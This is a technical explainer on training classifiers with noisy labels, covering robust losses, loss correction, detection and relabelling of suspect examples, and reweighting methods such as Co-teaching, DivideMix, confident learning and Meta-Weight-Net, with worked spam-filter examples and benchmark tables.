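Absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The total is 2 − 2*p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the label. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the losses for all *K* possible labels add up to 2*K* − 2 whatever the prediction, so absolute error is symmetric. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because with two classes its losses add up to 1.39 for a 50/50 prediction and 4.62 for a 99/1 prediction.

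The proof for class-dependent noise needs stricter conditions. Some model must reach a loss of zero on clean data, each class's correct label must be more common than any one wrong label, and no single loss may exceed *C*/(*K* − 1). The first two conditions already make the problem immune to noise, so training that ignores the noise would also succeed with enough data and a flexible enough model. Robust losses are useful in practice because real datasets are finite and networks memorise wrong labels. With 60% symmetric noise on handwritten digits, Ghosh and colleagues measured 98.0% accuracy for absolute error and 58.9% for cross-entropy.

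### Slow training and generalised cross-entropy

Absolute error does much worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with it for 2,000 passes through the data, and accuracy never rose above 38.29%. With cross-entropy, the same network reached 39.92% after seven passes.

The difference comes from the gradients. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the model's raw score for the recorded label, with absolute error halved to match the scale of the other losses.

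| Probability *p* of the recorded label | Cross-entropy, 1 − *p* | Generalised cross-entropy with *q* = 0.7, *p<sup>q</sup>*(1 − *p*) | Absolute error (halved), *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Absolute error produces almost no gradient when the model assigns a very low probability to the label. This protects the model from wrong labels, but an untrained network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 1%, so at first correct labels produce almost no gradient either. Difficult examples with correct labels have the same problem later in training.

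Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy as a compromise:

*L<sub>q</sub>* = (1 − *p<sup>q</sup>*)/*q*, with *q* between 0 and 1

"Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels" introduces a loss with a parameter *q*. The loss approaches cross-entropy as *q* goes to 0 and equals half the absolute error at *q* = 1. Zhang and Sabuncu used *q* = 0.7, which caps the loss at 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The loss is not exactly symmetric, but its sum over all labels is bounded, which limits how far noise can shift the best model. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, it reached 87.1% test accuracy, compared with 81.9% for cross-entropy and 67.0% for absolute error.

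With class-dependent noise that flipped 40% of the labels in five classes, generalised cross-entropy reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network assigned high probability to the wrong labels because the noise mixed up similar classes. Generalised cross-entropy discounts a label only while the model assigns it a low probability, so it offers little protection once the model has learned the error.

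### Newer losses and a comparison from July 2026

Many later losses start from the symmetry condition. *Normalised* losses divide the loss for the recorded label by the sum of the losses for all labels, which makes any positive loss symmetric. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes how researchers combine losses that train models too slowly with others that train them faster. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives another general method for making a loss symmetric and applies it to generalised cross-entropy. *Asymmetric* losses meet a weaker condition. If one label is more common than each of the others, predicting that label with certainty must give the lowest average loss.

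Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, compared 15 losses on human labelling errors. On the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, an eight-layer network reached 75.3% accuracy with generalised cross-entropy and 61.8% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100N, a ResNet-34 reached 51.6% with generalised cross-entropy and 49.7% with cross-entropy. Three losses designed for noisy labels did worse than cross-entropy there. Symmetric cross-entropy, a weighted average of cross-entropy and a form of absolute error, reached 48.5%. LogitClip, which limits the model's raw scores, reached 48.1%, and normalised cross-entropy reached 22.8%.

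Results from the same study with other kinds of noise show that a low noise rate does not explain the small gain on CIFAR-100N. Hu and Ma proposed two new losses, including BQF, which had the best results on most of the tests.

| CIFAR-100 labels | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | BQF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.4% | 64.6% | 71.5% |
| Symmetric noise, 40% | 40.0% | 57.5% | 64.6% |
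| Class-dependent noise, 40% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 60.3% |
| Synthetic instance-dependent noise, 40% | 41.9% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| Human errors (CIFAR-100N), about 40% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 59.8% |

Generalised cross-entropy loses about seven points on clean labels because it learns difficult examples poorly. Its gains outweigh this drop when the label errors are random, but not when they depend on the class. It also does well on the synthetic instance-dependent noise, so a loss function can help outside the conditions of its proof, but it did not do well on human errors. BQF avoids the drop on clean data and gains about ten points on CIFAR-100N. It adds pairwise comparisons between the recorded class and every other class, on the hypothesis that memorising wrong labels also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes.

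How researchers train the cross-entropy baseline affects these gaps. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Hu and Ma report generalised cross-entropy leading by 24 points, while Zhang and Sabuncu report a lead of five. Zhang and Sabuncu used a larger network and measured its accuracy at the point in training where it did best on held-out noisy labels, which limits the damage from memorisation. In *Drainage*, Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025) found that L1 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, also reduces overfitting with cross-entropy.

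### Why one matrix fails when errors depend on the example

Both approaches improve accuracy only slightly on Clothing1M, where the label errors depend on the image as well as its class. Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from hand-checked labels, and forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. The best loss in Hu and Ma's comparison raised it from about 68% to 70%. Training only on 50,000 hand-checked images gave 75.2%, and fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on those images gave 80.4%.

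The correction can fail even with a perfect matrix, as the legitimate newsletters from the previous section show. Annotators mark 80% of them as spam. The newsletters are a tenth of all mail, so if half of all mail is spam, 16% of legitimate emails have the wrong label, and the matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.16, 0.84). The correction then gives newsletters a (0.80 − 0.16)/0.84 = 76% probability of being spam, so the filter still blocks them.

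For other mail, the correction is too strong. Suppose some ordinary emails are ambiguous, with a 55% chance of being spam. Annotators label them correctly, but the correction lowers the probability to (0.55 − 0.16)/0.84 = 46%, so the filter now lets them through. A single matrix applies the average error rate to every email, so it corrects too little where errors are common and too much where they are rare.

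Estimating the noise matrix from anchor points would miss the problem, because the emails most likely to have the label "legitimate" are ordinary ones, which annotators never get wrong. The estimated matrix would show no noise, so the correction would change nothing.

Rare examples are also a problem for loss correction. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) analyses an example that appears several times in the data, each time with a new noisy label. If it appears often, loss correction probably leads the model to the true label. If it appears only a few times, the correction fails with substantial probability, because the wrong label can easily be more common by chance.

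### Corrections for each example

An obvious solution is to give each example its own matrix. The formulas for backward and forward correction stay the same, but the matrices are much harder to estimate. With ten classes, each matrix has 90 free entries, and most examples have only one label. *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) notes that such methods depend heavily on their estimates of the noise rates. They therefore need further assumptions or data. For example, *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* uses confidence scores to apply forward correction to each example separately.

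Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, reduce the number of unknowns by considering two classes and assuming that the chance of a label flip depends on the example's features but not on its true class. Each example then has a single flip rate *r*(*x*), and its transition matrix has the rows (1 − *r*(*x*), *r*(*x*)) and (*r*(*x*), 1 − *r*(*x*)). If the rates are right, minimising the corrected loss on noisy data is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss on clean data. For this to produce an accurate classifier, the ordinary loss must be classification-calibrated, as cross-entropy is, which means that a low enough loss guarantees a low error rate. The method improved accuracy on images, audio and tables, with both neural networks and gradient-boosted models.

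The assumption is strong. It fits a blurry scan that doctors misread equally often in both directions, but not a scan on which they often miss a disease and rarely report one that isn't there. It also makes the correction less necessary. *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise* also proves that the problem is already immune to noise under this assumption when flip rates are below 50%. The correction can therefore help when data is limited or the model memorises, but it does not add to what a model could learn from unlimited data.

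Taha and colleagues give the network an extra output, the drainage node, and use a loss that penalises probability placed there less than probability placed on a wrong class. The network can then mark an example as uncertain instead of choosing a class, and the method does not require estimating noise rates. When they replaced the labels of all handwritten 7s, 8s and 9s with random digits from 0 to 6, the trained network assigned test images of these digits to the drainage node. With high rates of instance-dependent or class-dependent noise, the method improved accuracy by up to 9% over earlier losses. But it depends on the wrong labels being inconsistent. If every 7 were labelled "1", training would not lead the network to use the drainage node.

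## Detecting suspect examples and removing or relabelling them

Loss correction with a single matrix applies the same error rates to every example of a class. Detection methods instead score each example by how doubtful its label looks and flag those past a cut-off as suspect. Training can then leave out the suspect examples, use them without their labels or use them with new labels.

### The small-loss rule and Co-teaching

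The small-loss rule treats the examples with the highest losses early in training as suspects. The simplest version trains only on the examples with the lowest losses. However, a network that selects its own training examples tends to reinforce its mistakes, because training on a mislabelled example lowers that example's loss and makes the network more likely to select it again.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks that start from different random weights. Both compute the loss of every example in a small batch, and each trains on the examples with the lowest losses in the other. Because the two networks make somewhat different mistakes, a wrong label that one has begun to fit may still have a high loss in the other. The method keeps nearly all examples at first, then drops a growing share, which reaches the noise rate in the tenth pass through the data, before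 the networks have memorised many wrong labels.

The table compares the test accuracy of ordinary training, a version of MentorNet in which a single network selects its own examples, and Co-teaching.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | One network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 50% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip, 45% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 50% | 25.2% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
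| CIFAR-100, pair-flip, 45% | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

Co-teaching's second network helps most with pair-flip noise on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, small-loss selection raises accuracy by 14 to 16 points under symmetric noise but barely changes it under pair-flip noise. Even under symmetric noise, other methods sometimes do better. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, forward correction reached 61.9% accuracy and Co-teaching 54.2%.

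Co-teaching needs to know the noise rate, and a wrong value can lower accuracy sharply. On handwritten digits with 45% pair-flip noise, Han and colleagues measured 87.6% accuracy when the method dropped 45% of the examples. Accuracy was 66.7% when it dropped half as many and 69.5% when it dropped one and a half times as many. Dropping 56% gave the best result, 97.9%, presumably because the extra examples included wrong labels that the networks had not ranked among the most suspect 45%.

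### DivideMix

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, estimate the cut-off from the losses and make use of the suspects. Their method also trains two networks. After a short warm-up on all the data, it repeats these steps in every pass:

1. It fits a mixture of two bell curves to one network's losses. The curve with the lower average represents correct labels, and the other represents wrong ones.
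2. For each example, it calculates the probability *w* that the loss belongs to the lower curve. Examples with *w* of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled.
3. The other network trains on this division. For a labelled example, the training target is *w* times the recorded label plus 1 − *w* times the network's own prediction. For an unlabelled example, the target is the average prediction of both networks.

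Suppose an image is labelled "cat", the weight *w* on that label is 0.6, and the network gives the image a 30% probability of being a cat and 70% of being a dog. The target is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72% cat and 28% dog. Sharpening the target raises the 72% to 87%. Training also blends random pairs of images and their targets, which makes memorisation harder. The loss for unlabelled examples is squared error, which has an upper limit, so a bad guess can do only limited damage.

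The first step works only if correct and wrong labels have different losses. They do with symmetric noise, but with class-dependent noise the network fits many wrong labels during the warm-up and becomes overconfident. Nearly all the losses are then close to zero, and the mixture cannot separate the two groups. Li, Socher and Hoi therefore penalise confident predictions during the warm-up, which spreads the losses out. In their example on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, most wrong labels then have higher losses than the correct ones.

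### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019) estimates how many labels of each class are wrong before identifying which ones. It usually splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no model can have memorised the labels it is used to check.

The method sets each class's threshold to the average probability that the model gives that class across the examples labelled with it. The thresholds are separate because models are often more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the thresholds are 0.85 for spam and 0.90 for legitimate mail. If the model gives an email labelled "spam" a 95% probability of being legitimate, that exceeds the threshold for legitimate mail, so the method counts the label as a likely error. If the probability is only 60%, neither class reaches its threshold, so the method does not count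 the label as a likely error, even though the model's best guess contradicts it.

The counts form a matrix with recorded labels as rows and confident predictions as columns. If 1,000 emails are labelled "spam", the model might confidently predict that 720 are spam and 80 are legitimate, and make no confident prediction for the other 200. The estimated error rate is then 80/800 = 10%, or 100 of the 1,000 emails. One version of the method removes the 100 emails labelled "spam" with the lowest predicted probability of being spam. Another takes each pair of classes separately and removes the examples whose predicted probability for the other class exceeds that for the recorded class by the most. *Confident Learning* used this approach to find existing label problems in datasets such as ImageNet and Amazon Reviews.

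### Voting among nearest neighbours

The fourth approach does not need a model trained on the noisy labels. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) uses a network trained on other data or without labels to turn each image into a list of numbers called features, so that similar images have similar features. Its method, SimiFeat, finds each image's ten nearest neighbours and flags the image's label if it differs from the most common label in the group. It repeats the vote 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images and keeps the flags that appear in more than half of the rounds. A second version ranks the examples of each recorded class by how well the neighbours support the label, and uses an estimated transition matrix to decide how many to flag.

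Using more neighbours averages out random errors, but also makes it more likely that some belong to another class. Suppose the noise rate is at most 40% and 80% of images share their true class with all of their five nearest neighbours. Going from five neighbours to 20 then raises Zhu, Dong and Liu's lower bound on the accuracy of the vote only if at least 53% of images share their true class with all 20.

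Detection therefore depends heavily on the quality of the features. The F1 score for detection combines the share of flags that are right with the share of wrong labels that are flagged. In the paper's tests on human labels for CIFAR-10, features from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, gave an F1 of 87%, while features learned from CIFAR-100 images without labels gave 60%.

Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, use the classifier's own features, taken just before its final layer. They find each example's nearest neighbours in a small auxiliary dataset and score the example by the share of those neighbours that have the same label. They then give the lowest-scoring examples the most common label among their neighbours. The idea came from an experiment with film reviews in which 10% of the labels were random. After training, mislabelled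 reviews were often more similar to reviews of their true class than to others.

### A common scheme and a benchmark

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) breaks detectors down into three choices: whether the predictions for an example come from a model that trained on it, how to measure the disagreement between prediction and label, and how to combine the measurements from different points in training.

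| Method | Did the model train on the example? | Measure of disagreement | Combination over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | Yes | Cross-entropy | None, only the current loss |
| DivideMix | Yes | Cross-entropy, with a cut-off from the mixture | None, only the latest pass |
| Confident learning | Usually not | Predicted probabilities, compared with class thresholds | None, a single saved model |
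| Area under the margin | Yes | Logit margin | Average of the margins over all passes |
| New combination by Pickler and colleagues | Yes | Logit margin | Margin of the averaged predictions |

Confident learning fits the scheme only loosely, because its thresholds depend on the whole dataset. SimiFeat doesn't fit, because it relies on a network trained elsewhere.

The logit margin is the model's highest raw score for any other class minus its score for the recorded label. It can distinguish examples that have the same cross-entropy. Suppose a model gives the recorded labels of two images a probability of 20% each. For the first image, it gives another class 75%. For the second, it spreads the remaining 80% over many classes, the most likely of which gets 10%. The cross-entropy is 1.61 for both. The margin is log(0.75/0.20) = 1.32 for the first image, which suggests that its label is wrong,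 and log(0.10/0.20) = −0.69 for the second, which suggests that the image is hard to classify.

To compare detectors with different cut-offs, Pickler and colleagues let each one select as many examples as there are wrong labels, and count the share of wrong labels it misses. With 50,000 images and a noise rate of 20%, a detector selects the 10,000 most suspicious images. If 2,000 of the 10,000 wrong labels are not among them, the score is 20%. In that case, 2,000 of the selected images must have correct labels, so the score is also the share of selected examples that are false alarms. They tested 25 variants in 17 settings, including these:

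| Share of wrong labels missed | CIFAR-100, symmetric, 20% | CIFAR-100, pair-flip, 20% | CIFAR-10N, worst labels, 40% | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 80.0% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 61.7% | 81.5% |
| Cross-entropy, last pass | 12.6% | 49.3% | 15.8% | 32.3% | 43.8% |
| Logit margin, last pass | 15.8% | 29.6% | 15.0% | 30.5% | 46.2% |
| Cross-entropy, averaged predictions | 9.8% | 41.4% | 15.4% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
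| Logit margin, averaged predictions | 9.5% | 17.7% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Confident learning, pruning by class | 13.7% | 63.1% | 16.5% | 38.4% | 44.7% |

The plain small-loss rule, which uses the loss from the last training pass, misses 49.3% of label errors when they follow a pattern, up from 12.6% when the same number do not. Using the logit margin of the averaged predictions reduces the 49.3% to 17.7%. Averaging helps because predictions fluctuate during training and the early ones come from before the model memorises the wrong labels. No detector was best in every setting, but this combination was close to the best in nearly all the image settings.

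The gains are much smaller on real errors. On Clothing1M, detection still misses 28.4% of the wrong labels. If experts corrected every selected label, the noise rate would fall from 38% to 11%. Removing the selected examples instead would leave about 18% of the remaining labels wrong.

A lower noise rate does not make the remaining errors easier to find. Only 9% of the majority-vote labels in CIFAR-10N are wrong, but the best detector missed 23.4% of those errors. The vote probably removes individual workers' mistakes and leaves errors on images that confuse most people.

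Confident learning usually uses predictions from models that never trained on the example being checked. These predictions require extra training runs and rarely helped. With pair-flip noise on CIFAR-100, they raised the misses of the last-pass logit margin from 29.6% to 47.3%. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because each model learns from less data and the scores of different models may not be comparable. The predictions did help in some cases, including on a dataset of human activities where the network had memorised many wrong labels.

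### Detecting errors in a trained model

Someone who takes over a finished model may have no record of its training. The model may also have already memorised the wrong labels, so the losses on mislabelled examples look normal. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) look for traces of the errors in the gradients.

An example's gradient, its adjustment to each weight, shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the label. The gradient equals 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the label, times a pattern that does not contain this factor. The method divides the gradient's absolute values by their sum, which cancels 1 − *p* and leaves the pattern.

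The method then averages the patterns of all examples with the same recorded label. For each example, it finds the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern, and recomputes the pattern with that class's label. It flags the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old class. The pattern of a cat labelled "dog", for instance, matches neither dogs nor cats well, but once the label changes to "cat", it matches the other cats.

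The authors trained an image classifier on the worst labels of CIFAR-10N. In the sample they checked, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. The table shows the share of labels that three methods flagged:

| Method | After 2 passes | After 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction differs from the label | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Most of the ten nearest neighbours have another label | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Gradient patterns | 38.8% | 28.9% |

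After 40 passes through the training data, the model reproduced 99% of the wrong labels, so comparing labels with its predictions found almost none of them. At that point, gradient patterns detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.757 for the loss. The AUC is the probability that a random wrong label looks more suspicious than a random correct one. The loss after only two passes had an AUC of 0.980, so anyone with an early copy of the model can do as well with the small-loss rule. On text, the gradient method averaged an AUC of only 0.723, but the other scores computed from the final model reached at most 0.58.

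These results also cast doubt on detectors that use the features of a fully trained classifier. After 40 passes, the nearest other class in feature space was the true class for at most 8% of the wrong labels, because memorisation had moved the features away from the true class. Dang and colleagues assume a noise rate of about 5–10%, so their method may be safer when few labels are wrong.

### Keeping consistent errors

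All these detectors flag labels that conflict with a pattern in the data. When the errors themselves form a pattern, a model fits them early and they no longer stand out.

*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* proposes a filter called CORES² that does not need the noise rate. It keeps an example if the loss for its recorded label is below the average loss over all possible labels. On CIFAR-100, Zhu, Dong and Liu measured an F1 of 92% for this filter with 60% symmetric noise and 0.02% with 30% pair-flip noise. Between the same two settings, confident learning fell from 79% to 53%, and SimiFeat's vote from 84% to 65%. The cut-off may explain CORES²'s drop. With pair-flip noise, a model that has learned how often each label occurs gives the wrong label a probability of about 30% and nearly all the other classes close to zero. The loss for the wrong label is then far below the average,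 so the filter keeps the example.

More subtle detectors have a milder form of the same weakness. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 1,000 species with 40% wrong labels. Their method found 97% of the wrong labels when these gave a random species, but 49% when the wrong labels for each species all gave the same related species. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the errors that confused classes from different broad groups and 28% of those that confused classes within a group.

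In the extreme case, wrong labels outnumber correct ones. Pickler and colleagues counted 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones in one class of Clothing1M, and most detectors did no better there than random selection. Filtering can even increase the noise. In the newsletter example, annotators mark 80% of legitimate newsletters as spam. A vote among similar emails flags the 20% with correct labels, because they are the minority. If the method relabels them, every legitimate newsletter is labelled spam, and the noise rate rises from 8% to 10%.

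### Discarding rare but correct examples

Detection can also wrongly flag correctly labelled examples that are unusual, such as a cat of a rare breed among thousands of tabbies. A network learns common patterns first, so the loss on these examples stays high for longer. Zhu, Dong and Liu point out that they can be harder to fit than a common kind of wrong label. *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* proves that CORES² never discards a correctly labelled example if the model gives its true class a higher probability than a random guess would, but rare examples are the most likely to fail this condition.

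Neighbour voting can also flag rare examples whose labels are correct. If a dataset contains only four images of some unusual kind, each has at most three similar images among its ten nearest neighbours. If the other seven neighbours all belong to one other class, the vote flags all four images.

Tests on clean data show how often detectors flag correct labels. On the official labels of CIFAR-10, Li, Fan and colleagues found that confident learning flags 0.3% of the examples, and a neighbour vote after two passes of training flags 0.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, they flag 4.6% and 10.0%. A tendency to discard examples with few similar ones could explain the increase, but the classes of CIFAR-100 are also easier to confuse, and a few of the official labels may be wrong. The experiment does not separate rare examples from ambiguous ones, so it is uncertain how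 many rare examples the detectors discard.

Detectors also remove correctly labelled examples from noisy data. Across 11 settings with fully trained models, 25% of the examples removed for a high loss had correct labels, compared with 15% of those removed by confident learning and 6% of those removed based on gradient patterns.

Test accuracy can hide the loss of correct examples. Co-teaching dropped 56% of the handwritten digits in each pass at a noise rate of 45%, so it must have dropped at least a fifth of the correct examples each time, yet accuracy rose to 97.9%. Most digits have thousands of near-duplicates, so the network could learn without the dropped ones. Rare kinds of examples have no such substitutes, but they are also rare in the test data, so a model that never learns them loses little average accuracy.

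### Replacing labels automatically

Relabelling keeps the image or text in the training data, but a wrong replacement adds a new error. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how these errors can build up during training. Many methods update labels early in training by mixing in the model's predictions. If the model has learned an easy but wrong pattern, or has not yet learned a difficult correct one, these updates move labels in the wrong direction, and the model then trains on its own mistakes. Votes among neighbouring examples are less reliable near the boundary between classes, where similar examples can rightly have different labels.

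Their method, CANOLA, waits longer before changing any labels. It trains one network on all the data and another on a growing set of examples that look reliable. After a warm-up, an example joins this set if the first network's prediction matches its label. Halfway through this stage, the rule tightens so that both networks' predictions must match the label. CANOLA then estimates a transition matrix from the second network's predictions and uses it to train that network further on all the data. Once the loss has stopped changing, it blends the predictions with the recorded labels, and it repeats the whole process until the labels settle.

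Nguyen and colleagues tested CANOLA on Clothing1M and on five image and text datasets that they had labelled with automatic annotation tools, which tend to make systematic errors. It reduced label error rates by about 25% on average, and by more where the noise was heavy. This was better than the other correction methods they tried.

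## Reweighting examples during training

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so a doubtful example can keep some influence on the model, whereas filtering either keeps it or removes it entirely. A weight of 0 removes the example, and equal weights for all examples give ordinary training. The weights can come from known label-flip rates, from the model's own losses or from a set of examples with trusted labels.

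### Importance weighting

Statisticians use importance weighting when their data comes from one distribution and their question is about another. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) applies it to label noise with two classes. An example's weight is the probability of its recorded label in clean data, divided by that label's probability in the noisy data.

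Suppose again that annotators mark 10% of spam as legitimate and 20% of legitimate mail as spam. An email with a 95% chance of being spam then has a 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 86.5% chance of being labelled "spam" and a 13.5% chance of being labelled "legitimate". A "spam" label gets a weight of 0.95/0.865 = 1.10, and a "legitimate" label gets 0.05/0.135 = 0.37. Over many such emails, the weighted labels are 95% "spam" and 5% "legitimate", as they would be in clean data.

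Nobody knows the clean probabilities, but with class-dependent noise they follow from the noisy ones:

weight = (*q* − *a*) / ((1 − *a* − *b*)*q*)

Here *q* is the probability of the recorded label in the noisy data, *a* is the rate at which the other class receives this label by mistake, and *b* is the rate of the opposite mistake. For the "legitimate" label above, the weight is (0.135 − 0.1)/(0.7 × 0.135) = 0.37 again. Liu and Tao prove that these weights can be used with any ordinary loss, and that training approaches the same result as on clean data if *q* and the flip rates are accurate. The true weights are never negative, so they avoid the negative losses of backward correction.

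Small errors in the estimates can change the weight a lot, however. If a model estimated *q* at 0.11 instead of 0.135, the weight would fall from 0.37 to 0.13. Liu and Tao estimate the flip rates from the lowest predicted probability of each label. This method relies on anchor points, as does the estimate of the transition matrix.

The formula also assumes that all examples of a class share a flip rate. In the newsletter example, where annotators mark 80% of legitimate newsletters as spam, the right weights would be 0 for newsletters labelled "spam" and 5 for those labelled "legitimate". The formula instead uses the average flip rate for legitimate mail, 16%, which gives weights of 0.95 and 1.19. After weighting, the newsletters' labels are still 76% "spam", as with loss correction.

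### Weights computed from the loss

Self-paced learning alternates between computing example weights from the current losses and training the model with those weights. It needs neither flip rates nor a trusted set. In the simplest version, which is a form of the small-loss rule, an example has a weight of 1 if its loss is below a cut-off λ and 0 otherwise. In a smoother version, the weight falls linearly from 1 at zero loss to 0 at λ. The cut-off rises during training, so harder examples enter later.

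Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, prove that such weights amount to a robust loss. A training step moves the model by the weight times the gradient of the example's loss. Ordinary training on another loss would produce the same step if that loss rose more slowly than the original, by a factor equal to the weight. To find this implicit loss, one integrates the weight from zero up to the current loss ℓ:

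| Weight for losses below λ (zero above) | Implicit loss below λ | Implicit loss above λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ℓ | λ |
| 1 − ℓ/λ | ℓ − ℓ²/(2λ) | λ/2 |

Above the cut-off, the implicit loss is constant, so a label that fits very badly has no effect on the model.

Generalised cross-entropy with a setting of 0.7 is likewise equivalent to cross-entropy with a weight of *p*<sup>0.7</sup>, where *p* is the model's probability for the recorded label. Loss-based weights therefore have the same trouble as robust losses with difficult examples and with wrong labels that the model has already learned.

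Weights that depend only on the loss also ignore part of what the model predicts, so they cannot distinguish two images with the same cross-entropy but different logit margins. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *Learning to Rectify for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*. Their method uses the label and all the logits to compute a correction to the logits.

When some classes are rare, researchers often give examples with high losses more weight, rather than less, because many of them belong to the rare classes. In a dataset with both rare classes and wrong labels, a high loss could indicate either a rare class or a wrong label. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, argue that a small trusted set is needed to decide which examples should get more weight.

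### Learning weights from a trusted set

Ren and colleagues choose the weights that would most reduce the loss on the trusted set. For each batch of noisy examples, their algorithm follows these steps:

1. Compute the gradient *g<sub>i</sub>* of each noisy example's loss.
2. Take a trial step. If θ stands for the model's parameters and α for the step size, the trial parameters are θ − α(*w*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>g<sub>n</sub>*). The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* are still unknown, so the result is a function of them.
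3. Compute the average loss on a batch of trusted examples with the trial parameters.
4. Differentiate this loss with respect to each weight, at the point where all the weights are zero.
5. If raising an example's weight would lower the trusted loss, give the example a weight proportional to the rate of decrease. Otherwise, set its weight to zero. Then scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
6. Go back to the original parameters and take the real step with these weights.

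The next batch starts from zero weights again. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

By the chain rule, the derivative in step 4 is −α times the dot product of *g<sub>i</sub>* and the average gradient of the trusted examples, *g*<sub>trusted</sub>. Before scaling, the weight is therefore proportional to

max { *g<sub>i</sub>* · *g*<sub>trusted</sub>, 0 }

An example gets a positive weight if it pushes the model's parameters in a similar direction to the trusted examples, and zero weight if it pushes them in the opposite direction.

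For example, a spam filter might have two inputs, one for features typical of newsletters and one for features typical of scams. Its two parameters start at zero, so it initially gives every email a 50% probability of being spam. With cross-entropy loss, an email's gradient is the predicted probability minus the label (1 for "spam", 0 for "legitimate"), times the inputs.

The batch contains two legitimate newsletters, each with inputs (2, 0). One is correctly labelled "legitimate", so its gradient is 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0). The other is wrongly labelled "spam", so its gradient is −0.5 × (2, 0) = (−1, 0). The trusted set contains a newsletter labelled "legitimate", with gradient (1, 0), and a scam with inputs (0, 2) labelled "spam", with gradient (0, −1). The average trusted gradient is (0.5, −0.5).

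The dot product is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.5 for the correctly labelled newsletter and −0.5 for the mislabelled one. After clipping and scaling, their weights are 1 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first parameter moves to −0.1, and the predicted probability that a newsletter is spam falls from 50% to 45%. In ordinary training, the two gradients would have cancelled out and the filter would have learned nothing about newsletters.

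Ren and colleagues tested the algorithm with 40% of the labels flipped, either to random classes or all to the same class. The trusted set had 1,000 images in the first case and ten per class in the second. They also tried drawing random weights for each batch, about half of them zero.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, random classes | CIFAR-100, random classes | CIFAR-10, same class | CIFAR-100, same class |
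|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR-10 with random errors, random weights produce nearly the whole gain. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which makes memorisation harder. The trusted set matters much more when all the mislabelled images are given the same class. Even in that case, ordinary training with early stopping, followed by further training on the trusted images, also reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

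A very small trusted set was enough in these experiments. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about two points lower with only 15 trusted images in total, and it stopped improving beyond about 100.

### Meta-Weight-Net

The algorithm computes new weights for every batch from a few gradients, so the weights fluctuate. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a small network, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, that maps an example's loss to a weight between 0 and 1. The trial step and the trusted loss are the same as before, but the derivative now changes the small network's parameters. If the gradients of examples with a certain loss tend to point in a similar direction to the trusted gradient, the update raises the weight for that loss.

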